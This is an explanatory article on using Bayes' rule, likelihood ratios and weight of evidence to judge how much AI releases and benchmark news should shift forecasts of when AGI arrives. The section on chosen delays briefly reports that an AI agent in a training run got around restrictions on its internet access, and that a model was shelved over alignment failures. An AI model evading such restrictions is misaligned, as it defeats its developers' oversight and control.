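# Likelihood ratios for AI developments under short and long timeline hypotheses

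## Bayes' rule applied to news about AI

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability theory that determines how much a new observation should change the probability a person gives to a hypothesis. The hypotheses here concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Much of the debate among people who forecast that date is about news, and most of the news is about new AI systems, or "models". For example, someone who puts a 30% probability on AGI by the end of 2030 can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the release of a new model should change that probability.

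A release may leave the probability that AGI is near unchanged, or move it most of the way to certainty. The size of the change depends on how probable the release was if AGI is near, divided by how probable it was if AGI is far.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives, including some probability that it never does. The short hypothesis is that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and the long hypothesis is that it arrives after 2040 or never. Wording them so that definite predictions follow is harder than it looks. A middle hypothesis covers 2031 to 2040, but to keep the arithmetic simple, we give the short hypothesis 30% and the long hypothesis the other 70% for now. A probability held before an observation is called the prior, and the probability held after it is called the posterior. The 30% is an illustration, as is every other number below that has no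 named source.

### What a release consists of

A development is any observed event that someone offers as evidence about timelines, such as a release, a score, a failure or a delay. Most developments involve large language models, which companies train in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. To make a reasoning model, the company adds reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, until the model works through a long chain of thought before it answers.

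The release comes with benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and people say it has "fallen".

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. The figure also depends on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which shifted somewhat. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore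 separates the current version from the original one of March 2025, and comparisons between horizons are more reliable when both come from the same version.

### The rule in odds form

A likelihood is the probability of a development if a given hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the term unfortunate but by now unavoidable. It confuses newcomers because the likelihood of a development under the short-timeline hypothesis differs from the probability of that hypothesis. To find the likelihood, one assumes the hypothesis is true, however far-fetched it seems, and considers what news to expect. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, describes this as mentally inhabiting the world in question. This is harder to do for someone else's theory of AI than for a biased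 coin.

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under the short hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the long one. Above 1 it favours short timelines, below 1 it favours long ones, and at exactly 1 the development has no bearing on the question. Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other, so 30% against 70% makes odds of 3 to 7. Writing S for the short hypothesis, L for the long one and E for the development, Bayes' rule in odds form is

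$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid L)}$$

In words: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

If this morning's release was twice as probable under the short hypothesis as under the long one, the odds on the short hypothesis rise from 3:7 to 6:7. Since 6/(6+7) is 0.46, its probability rises from 30% to 46%. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 would instead give odds of 3.3:7, or 32%, and a ratio of 10 would give 30:7, or 81%.

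Only the ratio of the likelihoods affects the update. A release with probabilities of 80% and 40% under the two hypotheses has the same effect as one with probabilities of 2% and 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* adds that upper and lower bounds on the ratio can still be useful when exact values are out of reach. A forecaster who starts at 30% and knows only that the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.5 should end up between 26% and 39%.

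Likelihoods can come from counting when good records exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with under 6% of those who survived. Learning that the person was at least 75 therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten. This raises the probability of death only from 0.9% to 8.2%, whereas the same factor raised the AGI forecaster's probability from 30% to 81%, because the forecaster started with a higher prior. No comparable records exist for worlds in which AGI came early or late, so the likelihoods for AI news have to come from judgment or from a quantitative model of progress.

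The rule holds for any two hypotheses from a longer list, so the middle hypothesis can be included again. A forecaster might assign 30% to short, 30% to middle and 40% to long, and then see a release whose likelihoods under them are 60%, 45% and 30%. The likelihood ratio of short to long is 2, so the odds between them double from 3:4 to 6:4. But the forecaster's belief in AGI by 2030 rises only to 41%, because the release was also fairly probable under the middle hypothesis, which keeps about the same share. If the release had been as probable under middle as under short, the belief would have risen only to 37.5%.

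### Developments that fit both hypotheses

The common mistake with AI news is to ask whether a development fits short timelines without asking how well it fits long ones. A series of steadily improving models, for example, fits short timelines, but it fits equally well with a world in which models keep improving steadily for decades and AGI arrives in 2060.

Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collects articles written for internal use at the CIA. The chapter *Improving Intelligence Analysis* warns analysts not to be misled by the amount of evidence for a favoured hypothesis, since the same evidence may be consistent with others. Heuer's remedy, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, which the analyst uses to look for "diagnosticity", the power of an item to tell the hypotheses apart. In the terms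 used here, a development is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1.

A matrix for AI news, with invented likelihoods and a prior of 30%, might run as follows.

| Development | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company calls its new model its most capable yet | 99% | 99% | 1 | 30% |
| The new model beats its predecessor on most benchmarks | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
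| The new model does not beat its predecessor on most benchmarks | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 18% |
| Within a year, a model does something that nearly all specialists had placed a decade away | 4% | 1% | 4 | 63% |

Better benchmark scores fit the short hypothesis well, with a 95% probability if AGI is near, but they shift the belief by only one percentage point. The feat that specialists had placed a decade away was improbable even on the short hypothesis. It still shifts the belief more than anything else in the table, because it was four times as likely on the short hypothesis as on the long one.

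### Weight of evidence

Likelihood ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, even though 2 is farther from 1. Taking the logarithm of the ratio, which is called the weight of evidence, removes this asymmetry. Weights of evidence are also added where likelihood ratios would be multiplied.

British codebreakers used the measure heavily during the Second World War. Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Turing named the units. With logarithms to base 10, the unit is the ban, named after Banbury, the town where a printer produced the sheets on which the codebreakers entered their scores. A deciban is a tenth of a ban. A factor of 2 is 3 decibans, a factor of 10 is 10 decibans, and a factor of one half is minus 3 decibans.

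*Weight of Evidence*, a later survey by Good, states Bayes' rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The forecaster at 30% starts at minus 3.7 decibans. A likelihood ratio of 2 brings the total to minus 0.7, a little short of even odds, and a ratio of 10 brings it to plus 6.3.

Percentage points are a poor substitute for likelihood ratios, as Good demonstrates with two shifts of 25 points. Going from 50% to 75% takes a likelihood ratio of 3, but no finite amount of evidence can move a probability from 75% to 100%. Percentage points also distort small changes near zero. Going from 1% to 3% takes a ratio of about 3, while going from 50% to 52% takes a ratio of 1.08, so a headline that reports both as "two points" hides the difference.

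One deciban corresponds to a factor of 5/4, and Good thought it about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgment can perceive; in the earlier paper he allowed that the limit might be half a deciban. A ratio of 1.1 comes to 0.4 decibans, below either figure. If he was right, a person who distinctly feels this morning's release shift their view is either giving it a larger ratio than 1.1 or overreacting. (Whether a long run of such small weights adds up to a large one is another matter, and depends on how far the events are independent.)

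Good's example of weighing evidence is a die that may be loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six favours "loaded" by a factor of 2, or 3 decibans. Every other face favours "fair" by a factor of 5/4, or 1 deciban. So even if the die is loaded, about two throws in three will count as evidence that it is fair. Evidence for "loaded" still accumulates in the long run, by about a third of a deciban per throw on average, because each six counts three times as much as any other face. Evidence about AGI could easily follow the same pattern, with many uneventful months that weakly favour one hypothesis and an occasional event that strongly favours the other.

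### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the model comes out, the forecaster can already list what might happen and work out where each outcome would leave the 30%. These possible posteriors are not free to fall anywhere. Their average, with each posterior weighted by the probability of its outcome, must equal the prior. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gave the principle that name, and the proof is short. The short hypothesis is true either together with the development or without it, so

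$$P(S) = P(S \mid E)\,P(E) + P(S \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The benchmark rows of the table are an example. The forecaster gives the new model a probability of 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 90% = 91.5% of beating its predecessor. If it does, the forecaster's belief rises from 30% to 31.1%. If it does not, which has a probability of 8.5%, the belief falls to 17.6%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 30%.

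This forecaster is rationally more than 90% sure of moving up. The expected change in a coherent forecaster's belief must still be zero, so a likely small rise has to be balanced by an unlikely large fall. Someone who expects a rise on average should raise the belief today instead of waiting for the release.

The principle also limits how likely a large change in belief can be. Suppose the forecaster at 30% sees an 80% chance of being at 50% once the next big model is out. That outcome alone contributes 40% (80% of 50%) to the expected posterior, which would exceed the 30% prior even if the forecaster fell to zero in every other case. In general, the probability that a belief will grow by a factor of x cannot exceed 1/x. From 30%, the chance of reaching 60% is at most one half, and the chance of reaching 90% is at most one third. People who predict that the next model will shock them often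 violate this limit, and they can correct the error by moving their current estimate toward the one they expect to hold.

Yudkowsky takes an example of a flagrant violation from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their judges reasoned. The judges treated an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches take care to seem virtuous. Some commentary on AI makes the same mistake. One observer takes a strong release as a sign that AGI is near, and a weak release as a sign that the company is keeping its best model back. Another takes every failure as proof that the method is hopeless and every success as proof that the test was too easy. Both are wrong because the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100% under each hypothesis. If one outcome is more probable under the short hypothesis than under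 the long one, some other outcome must be less probable under it. The mistake is hard to notice because only one outcome happens, and an onlooker doesn't hear how the observer would have explained the others. Writing down the likelihoods of each outcome under both hypotheses before the release makes the mistake visible.

This average uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who thinks those probabilities are wrong will expect the forecast to drift. Good credits Turing with the result that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative. An observer convinced that AGI is decades away should therefore expect the forecaster at 30% to lower that estimate over the years, and an observer convinced that AGI is close should expect the forecaster to raise it. The forecaster, who is convinced of neither, should expect to stay at 30% on average.

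## Stating the short and long hypotheses so that they predict something

A forecaster can't predict next year's benchmark scores from the hypothesis "AGI arrives by the end of 2030" alone, because it gives a deadline but doesn't describe the years before it. The forecaster also needs a pathway, which is a specific story of how AGI comes early or late.

Suppose the best model of October 2026 has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and AGI will need one of 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 125, or about seven doublings. If it doubles at a steady rate and AGI arrives at the end of 2030, each doubling takes about seven months. If AGI arrives at the end of 2040 instead, each doubling takes about two years. The horizon in October 2027 would be near 50 hours in the first case and about 22 hours in the second, so testing models then could distinguish the two.

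Most of that prediction came from the assumptions about steady growth and about what AGI requires. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a horizon of a hundred working years can keep the seven-month doubling and still expect AGI only around 2035. A reading of 50 hours next year would then be no evidence for 2030 over 2035. The required horizon is very uncertain. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, one forecaster wonders whether automating coding would take a horizon of one month (at 80% success) or one of 100 years.

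### The milestone

People who argue about when AGI will arrive are often forecasting different things. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, warns that for someone with timelines of a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. It counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold the blog admits is arbitrary. A much lower bar is "adequacy", where AI systems left alone would make some progress, however painfully. A higher one is "supremacy", where removing the humans would speed the work up. The blog expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and supremacy perhaps three years after that, so a cut-off at the end of 2030 could easily fall between the two.

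The AI Futures Project avoids the word AGI in its forecasts and uses narrower milestones. An Automated Coder can replace an AGI project's entire coding staff. A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what AGI means here. A good score on a coding benchmark is direct evidence about the first milestone, but relating it to the second requires an assumption about how soon skill at coding leads to skill at everything else. The project calls the way it translates AI research ability into general ability very rough. The same score can therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3 for an early Automated Coder and 1.3 for early AGI.

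Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public, has separate questions about a "weakly general" AI system and a "general" one. The weaker question, cited here under its older title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which it imitates a human in conversation, and score at least 90% on a test of common-sense reading. The system must also beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A company that trains on much of the web can hardly promise that, so the question might stay open after AI systems have every ability on the list.

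Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria for the general system, which include passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, scoring at least 90% on a broad set of expert questions, and using a robot to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, finds this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags, so a system might do most remote jobs and still fail to assemble the Ferrari. But the criteria don't mention long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might also pass without being able to do most remote jobs. A robot that assembles model cars would therefore be strong evidence about the Metaculus question but weak evidence about AGI as defined here.

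At one point in 2026, the median dates on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Forecasters gave the weakly general system a 75% chance of arriving by 1 November 2029. A reader who uses these forecasts as a prior would give the short hypothesis a probability of more than 75% if it is defined by the weakly general system, but barely over 50% if it is defined by the general one.

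Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a much higher bar. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit, and the median expert's date is 2050. A 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites shows an even larger gap, with a median answer of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

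### Cut-off dates and the years between

If the long hypothesis began on 1 January 2031, it would include worlds almost identical to those in which AGI arrives in December 2030, and no development could distinguish between them. Leaving out 2031 to 2040 keeps the two hypotheses far enough apart that they can predict different things for next year.

The drawback is that a ratio of short to long leaves out medium timelines, which some developments mainly favour. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. The AI company Anthropic officially expected "powerful AI", smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields, by early 2027. The post instead predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as fast and would usually complete tasks nearly a day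 long. It treats that outcome as a reason to lower the probability of fully automated AI research before 2029 and to raise the probability that current methods lead to powerful AI within 15 years. Classifying such a year only as evidence for shorter or longer timelines would leave out half of that update.

A fixed date also makes the short hypothesis more demanding as the years pass. In the example with seven doublings, if the horizon is still 16 hours at the end of 2027, the steady pathway to 2030 would then need a doubling about every five months instead of every seven, and the likelihoods for the next release would have to change. Someone who says every January that AGI is five years away never has to make that correction, because their predicted date moves a year later each time.

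Published medians often leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert thought 80% likely. If the two medians can be combined, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%), rather than the 50% that the date alone suggests.

### Pathways and their weights

Each hypothesis usually contains several pathways. AGI by 2030 might come from a steady trend, from a trend that steepens, or from a breakthrough after some unremarkable years. These imply different things about the next model. The likelihood of a development E under the short hypothesis S is an average over the pathways, in which each counts according to its weight:

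$$P(E \mid S) = \sum_i P(\text{pathway}_i \mid S) \times P(E \mid \text{pathway}_i)$$

The weight of a pathway is its probability if the hypothesis is true, so the weights within each hypothesis add up to 1.

In an invented example, a company's new flagship model lands exactly on the existing trend. The probability of this result is 0.6 on a short pathway with steady progress, 0.1 on a short pathway with a sudden jump, and 0.4 under the long hypothesis as a whole. The second figure is low because a jump would probably have put the model off the trend.

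| Weights (steady / jump) | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 60 / 40 | 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 | 0.4 | 1 | 30% |
| 30 / 70 | 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 21% |

The forecasters in the top and bottom rows start with the same probability of AGI by 2030, and they agree on how probable the release was on each pathway. They update in opposite directions only because they disagree about how AGI would come if it came early, which people rarely discuss when they argue about a release.

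The 0.4 under the long hypothesis is also a weighted average. It might combine a 60% chance of a steady climb toward a very distant goal, where the probability of an on-trend model is again 0.6, with a 40% chance of a plateau, where it is 0.1. The release would then be equally likely on the steady short pathway and the steady long one. It is evidence that progress is steady, and it favours whichever hypothesis puts more weight on steady progress.

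The release also changes the weights on the pathways. The forecaster who began at 70/30 should now hold 93/7, since 0.42 of the 0.45 probability came from the steady pathway, and should use the new weights for the next release. The one who began at 30/70 should now hold 72/28, so a single model narrows their disagreement about how AGI would come early from 40 percentage points to 21.

The cut-off date also affects the weights. If the current trend reaches AGI comfortably before the deadline, most short worlds are steady ones. If it doesn't, most short worlds contain a jump, and on-trend releases count against the hypothesis. Redwood Research gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6% and thought it would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough. It estimated that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen roughly once per decade. An on-trend release is therefore evidence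 against powerful AI by early 2027, though it might support AGI by 2035.

Sometimes the pathways differ in how they explain what has already happened. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, and in December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considered two explanations. The first was that the trend might be starting to bend upward, as it eventually must, because AI systems that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The second was that companies had begun to devote much more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that the extra growth would fade once reinforcement learning took up most of the total. He leaned toward the second, partly because other benchmarks had sped up as well. Both explanations fit the growth up to that point about equally well, but they make opposite predictions about later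 growth.

### Inhabiting a hypothesis

To estimate the likelihoods, a forecaster has to reason as if each hypothesis were true. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* says this takes more than assuming the hypothesis. The forecaster must understand its mechanics in enough detail to add an imaginary observation and work out what else would change. For someone else's theory, the essay suggests passing the Ideological Turing Test as a minimum, which means explaining an opposing view so well that its supporters take the speaker for one of their own. It adds that the original proponents of the main theories about AI often can't do this for one another's views.

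A Redwood Research post derives intermediate predictions from a short timeline that its author did not believe. Anthropic had published a date for powerful AI but almost no predictions for the months before it, so the author assumed smooth progress and worked backward from March 2027. AI would have to fully automate AI research by February 2027 and research engineering by December 2026. In September 2026, engineers would be working about five times as fast as they would without AI. In June, they would be almost three times as fast, and AI would usually succeed at tasks that take an employee two weeks. In March 2026, they would be 1.8 times as fast, and AI would usually succeed at tasks that take a day. Slower progress by June 2026 would therefore be evidence against this pathway nine months before powerful AI was due. If Anthropic had instead expected a sudden breakthrough the following winter,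 ordinary progress in June would have been only weak evidence against its forecast.

The post also explains why one existing prediction was of little use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. But the share of code that AI writes has no clear relation to how much faster the work goes. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably writing most of the code the company kept. Even if the 90% prediction had been correct, it would have been consistent with very different timelines, so a pathway needs to be stated in quantities that differ between those timelines.

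The same exercise leaves some gaps when applied to AGI by the end of 2030. On a steady pathway, AI does tasks of several weeks, and then several months, well before the deadline, and engineers at AI companies become several times as productive. That makes it fairly easy to say what a disappointing 2028 would look like. On a jump pathway, 2028 may be disappointing even if AGI arrives on time. Someone who believes in the jump should be able to name something that would be different in 2028 if it were coming, such as the kind of research that companies pay for. If nothing would be different, no development before the jump can be evidence for or against it.

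The long hypothesis is harder to inhabit. It is easy to treat it as the denial of the short one, but a denial gives no likelihoods. The LessWrong essay asks for at least one concrete explanation of the evidence so far, and ideally two. A person who imagines 2041 without AGI has to accept everything that models could already do in 2026 and then explain what went wrong. The AI Futures Project describes two possible obstacles that would do as starting points:

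- AI systems might remain poor at learning on the job, or need far more data than people do to pick up a skill. Benchmark scores could then keep rising for years, while companies found that the systems never got much better at a particular job by doing it.
- Growth in chips, investment, energy or research staff might slow. The trends would then bend at about the time that spending did, and would bend for every company at once.

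A record score on a fixed benchmark is quite likely on the first of these and less likely on the second. A forecaster who hasn't separated the two will tend to give the score the likelihood that "AI is overhyped" seems to imply, which is usually too low. This inflates the ratio in favour of short timelines, so sceptics who do it count the score too heavily against their own view.

### Delays that people choose

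AGI might also come late because people hold it back. For anyone reading the news for evidence, this is very different from a technical obstacle, and the events of 2026 show why.

Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Later that month it shelved the release of a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The newsletter thezvi attributes this to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. A day after shelving the flagship, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it advertised as close in intelligence to the existing GPT-6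 Astra. Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index.

The pauses are some evidence that AGI is technically close, because a company has less cause to halt training over what its models might do if those models have stopped improving. They are also some evidence that AGI will arrive later than it could. Someone who only counts releases would miss the first inference, since a missing flagship and two interruptions are roughly what a plateau would look like.

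An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability that AGI would be feasible by the end of 2030 if developers went as fast as they could, and a 75% probability that, if it is feasible, nobody delays it past the deadline. The chance that it arrives in time is then 30%. Now the pauses happen, and the forecaster judges them 1.5 times as likely if AGI is feasible by 2030 as if it isn't, which raises the 40% to 50%. But the pauses also make further restraint look more likely, so the forecaster lowers the 75% to 50%. The chance of AGI by 2030 is now 25%, five points lower than before, even though the probability that it is feasible by then has risen by ten points.

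Some forecasts allow for slowdowns and others assume none, and forecasters often don't say which. The Metaculus questions ask when a system will be devised, tested and announced, so a slowdown would affect the answer. In the copy at Longterm Wiki, forecasters list strong US regulation and a war over Taiwan among the factors that affect the date. The forecasters who defined the Automated Coder implied in their documentation that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them were assuming none. In August 2026 they made all their forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A pause should now change those forecasts only through what it reveals about the technology, but it should push a Metaculus date back.

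The short and long hypotheses used here concern actual arrival, so the middle and long hypotheses include a pathway, with its own weight, in which arrival is feasible by 2030 but held back. Before 2026 a forecaster might have left this pathway out or given it a few percent. That makes a voluntary pause look improbable under the long hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio comes out too high.

Technical and political delays aren't always easy to tell apart. If companies cannot get capable agents to stay within their instructions, the agents can't do much of the work that AGI would have to do, so the delay is technical even though it begins with a decision to hold a model back. The release of GPT-6.1 Sol a day after GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved is a reason to doubt that Astra's problem was so general. Several flagship models in a row shelved for the same fault, with no comparable model released in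 their place, would be much better evidence of a technical obstacle.

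## Estimating a ratio by judgment, and why most come out near one

Once the hypotheses are clear and their pathways have weights, a forecaster still has to choose two likelihoods for each piece of news. People are bad at judging how probable something was once they know that it happened, so a fixed procedure helps:

1. Describe the development as someone could have described it beforehand, for example in a question on a forecasting site.
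2. List what else could have happened.
3. Give every outcome on the list a probability under each hypothesis, so that the probabilities under each add up to 100%.
4. Divide the probability of the actual outcome under the short hypothesis by its probability under the long one.
5. Repeat with a coarser description and a finer one.
6. Report a range that covers the plausible answers.

In an invented example, a forecaster is waiting for a company's next flagship model. The current model scores 50 on a general index of ability, and the forecaster lists what might happen within six months.

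| Outcome | If short | If long | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new flagship | 10% | 15% | 0.7 |
| New flagship, gain of 3 points or less | 20% | 30% | 0.7 |
| New flagship, gain of 4 to 8 points | 45% | 40% | 1.1 |
| New flagship, gain of 9 points or more | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |

The company then releases a flagship that gains 8 points, which has a ratio of 1.1 in the table. If the forecaster describes the event more coarsely, as the release of a new flagship, the likelihoods are 90% and 85% and the ratio is 1.06. A finer description, a gain of 7 or 8 points, might have likelihoods of 18% and 14% and a ratio of 1.3. The forecaster reports a range of 1.1 to 1.3, which raises a prior of 30% to between 32% and 36%.

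A more detailed description keeps more of the evidence, so its ratio is better if the forecaster can estimate it. Irrelevant detail doesn't change the ratio. For example, a release on a Tuesday is less probable than a release on any day, but by the same factor under both hypotheses. However, very detailed descriptions have likelihoods of a fraction of a percent, and a small error in one of them can double the ratio.

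### Four reasons for ratios near 1

Most AI news gets a likelihood ratio near 1 when forecasters estimate it this way. One reason is that short and long timelines share much of their near-term path. In the earlier example, a 16-hour time horizon would grow in three months to about 22 hours on the steady pathway to 2030 and about 17 hours on the steady pathway to 2040. A change in the test's tasks could hide that difference. Some long pathways also match the short one exactly until a plateau begins in, say, 2028, so nothing that happens before then can distinguish them from it.

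Ratios also come out near 1 because developments are described coarsely. "The new model is better" covers both small gains, which favour long timelines, and large gains, which favour short ones. The ratio for a combined outcome is an average of the ratios for its parts, weighted by their probabilities under the long hypothesis, so it is closer to 1 than the most extreme of those ratios.

Publicity adds to the problem, because people hear about the most striking event of the month without hearing how many candidates there were. Suppose each of 100 independent benchmarks has a 5% chance of a startling jump in a given month if timelines are short and a 3% chance if they are long. A jump on a benchmark the forecaster picked in advance has a ratio of 1.7. But the chance of at least one jump across all 100 is 99% under the short hypothesis and 95% under the long one, a ratio of only 1.04. A forecaster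 who sees one headline about a jump therefore learns almost nothing about timelines. Counting the jumps on all 100 benchmarks would be much more informative.

Finally, much of the news has causes that are unrelated to timelines. Marketing departments choose names and release dates, and a model may come out in March because a competitor's came out in February. Suppose that technical progress determines whether a certain kind of announcement happens on only a fifth of occasions. On those occasions its probability is 0.8 under the short hypothesis and 0.2 under the long one, a strong signal of 4 to 1. On all other occasions its probability is 0.5 under either. Averaging over the two kinds of occasion gives

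$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.56}{0.44} \approx 1.3$$

The undiluted signal would have raised a 30% probability to 63%, but the diluted one raises it only to 35%. A stronger signal would hardly help. Even if, whenever progress decided the matter, the announcement were certain under the short hypothesis and impossible under the long one, the ratio would be only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Finding out what caused the particular event helps far more. If a company delays a model and the forecaster learns that the cause was a failed training run rather than a clash with a trade fair, the full ratio applies again, in this case inverted from 4 to 1/4.

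### The argument against learning from dramatic events

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people should barely change their views after a single event, however dramatic. His main example is the COVID lab-leak theory. He imagines someone who, before COVID, was undecided whether the chance of a pandemic from a lab leak was 33% or 10% per decade, and so forecast about 21% for the next decade. Proof that COVID leaked from a lab would raise that forecast to only 27.5%, and proof that it did not would lower it to 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably also ban it at 20%.

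By the same numbers, the leak would be quite strong evidence for the first theory over the second, with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 that moves the odds from 50–50 to 76–24. The forecast moves so little because even someone certain of the first theory would put the chance of another leak pandemic at only 33%. With AI timelines, the forecaster wants to know the probability of the hypotheses themselves, so a ratio of 3.3 would raise the favored hypothesis from 30% to 59%. Alexander's calculation shows that a large update about a theory can leave a forecast nearly unchanged, but not that dramatic events have ratios near 1.

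His other examples better support small updates about AI. In a community of 10,000 people, he estimates from surveys that about 1,000 have sexually harassed someone, so a news story about one of them should not change anyone's opinion of the community. This example also illustrates the problem of publicity. He also argues that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, analysts could have estimated from smaller attacks that an enormous one would happen perhaps once in 50 years, and so would have had little to revise when it came. Similarly, a forecaster who expects about one astonishing AI release a year under both hypotheses has no reason to update when this year's release arrives.

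Alexander allows for exceptions. An event may reveal a flaw in the model behind a forecast, or the forecaster may have thought it so unlikely that a single occurrence calls for a big change. A forecaster can also learn a lot from one observation when the question is more about how the world works than about how often something happens. AGI timelines belong partly in this last group, because AGI has never arrived before, whereas a new mass shooting can be compared with over a hundred earlier ones.

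Bet On It's *Against Recent Events* similarly argues that all of human history outweighs anything that happened last week or last year, apart from a few huge outliers each century. This is good advice about human nature or war but less useful for AI, where much of the relevant evidence is only a few years old.

### What forecasters expect to change their minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI risk, tested how informative such events can be when people deliberately look for them. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, for about an hour each. The interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability substantially. They were asked to choose events with at least a 10% chance of happening.

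The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one, and the ratings helped narrow the list to 13 for a longer survey, which included two popular questions from forecasting sites. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, estimating how likely the event was and what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts, who were much more worried about AI, answered random subsets of the questions.

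McCaslin and colleagues report each update as a relative risk, which is the probability of extinction given the event divided by the prior probability of extinction. For the questions about events by 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' relative risks lay between 1 and 1.5, and the middle half of the experts' between 1.0 and 1.2. These updates are small, given that the interviews were meant to find events that would change people's minds.

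| Event by 2030 | Superforecasters' average relative risk | Experts' average relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own | 1.0 | 1.6 |

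The 13.4 comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On average, the others would not change their estimates.

A relative risk can be converted to a likelihood ratio by dividing the odds after the update by the odds before it. The experts' average probability of extinction was 17%. A relative risk of 1.9 raises that to 32%, which takes the odds from 0.20 to 0.48, so the likelihood ratio is 2.3. For very small probabilities, such as the superforecasters' average of 0.25%, the two measures are nearly the same unless the update is very large.

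Part of the clustering near 1 comes from the study's design. By conservation of expected evidence, an event can multiply the probability someone assigns to extinction by at most 1 divided by the event's probability. The experts gave the 2030 events an average probability of 42%, which allows relative risks up to about 2.4, but most of theirs were below 1.2.

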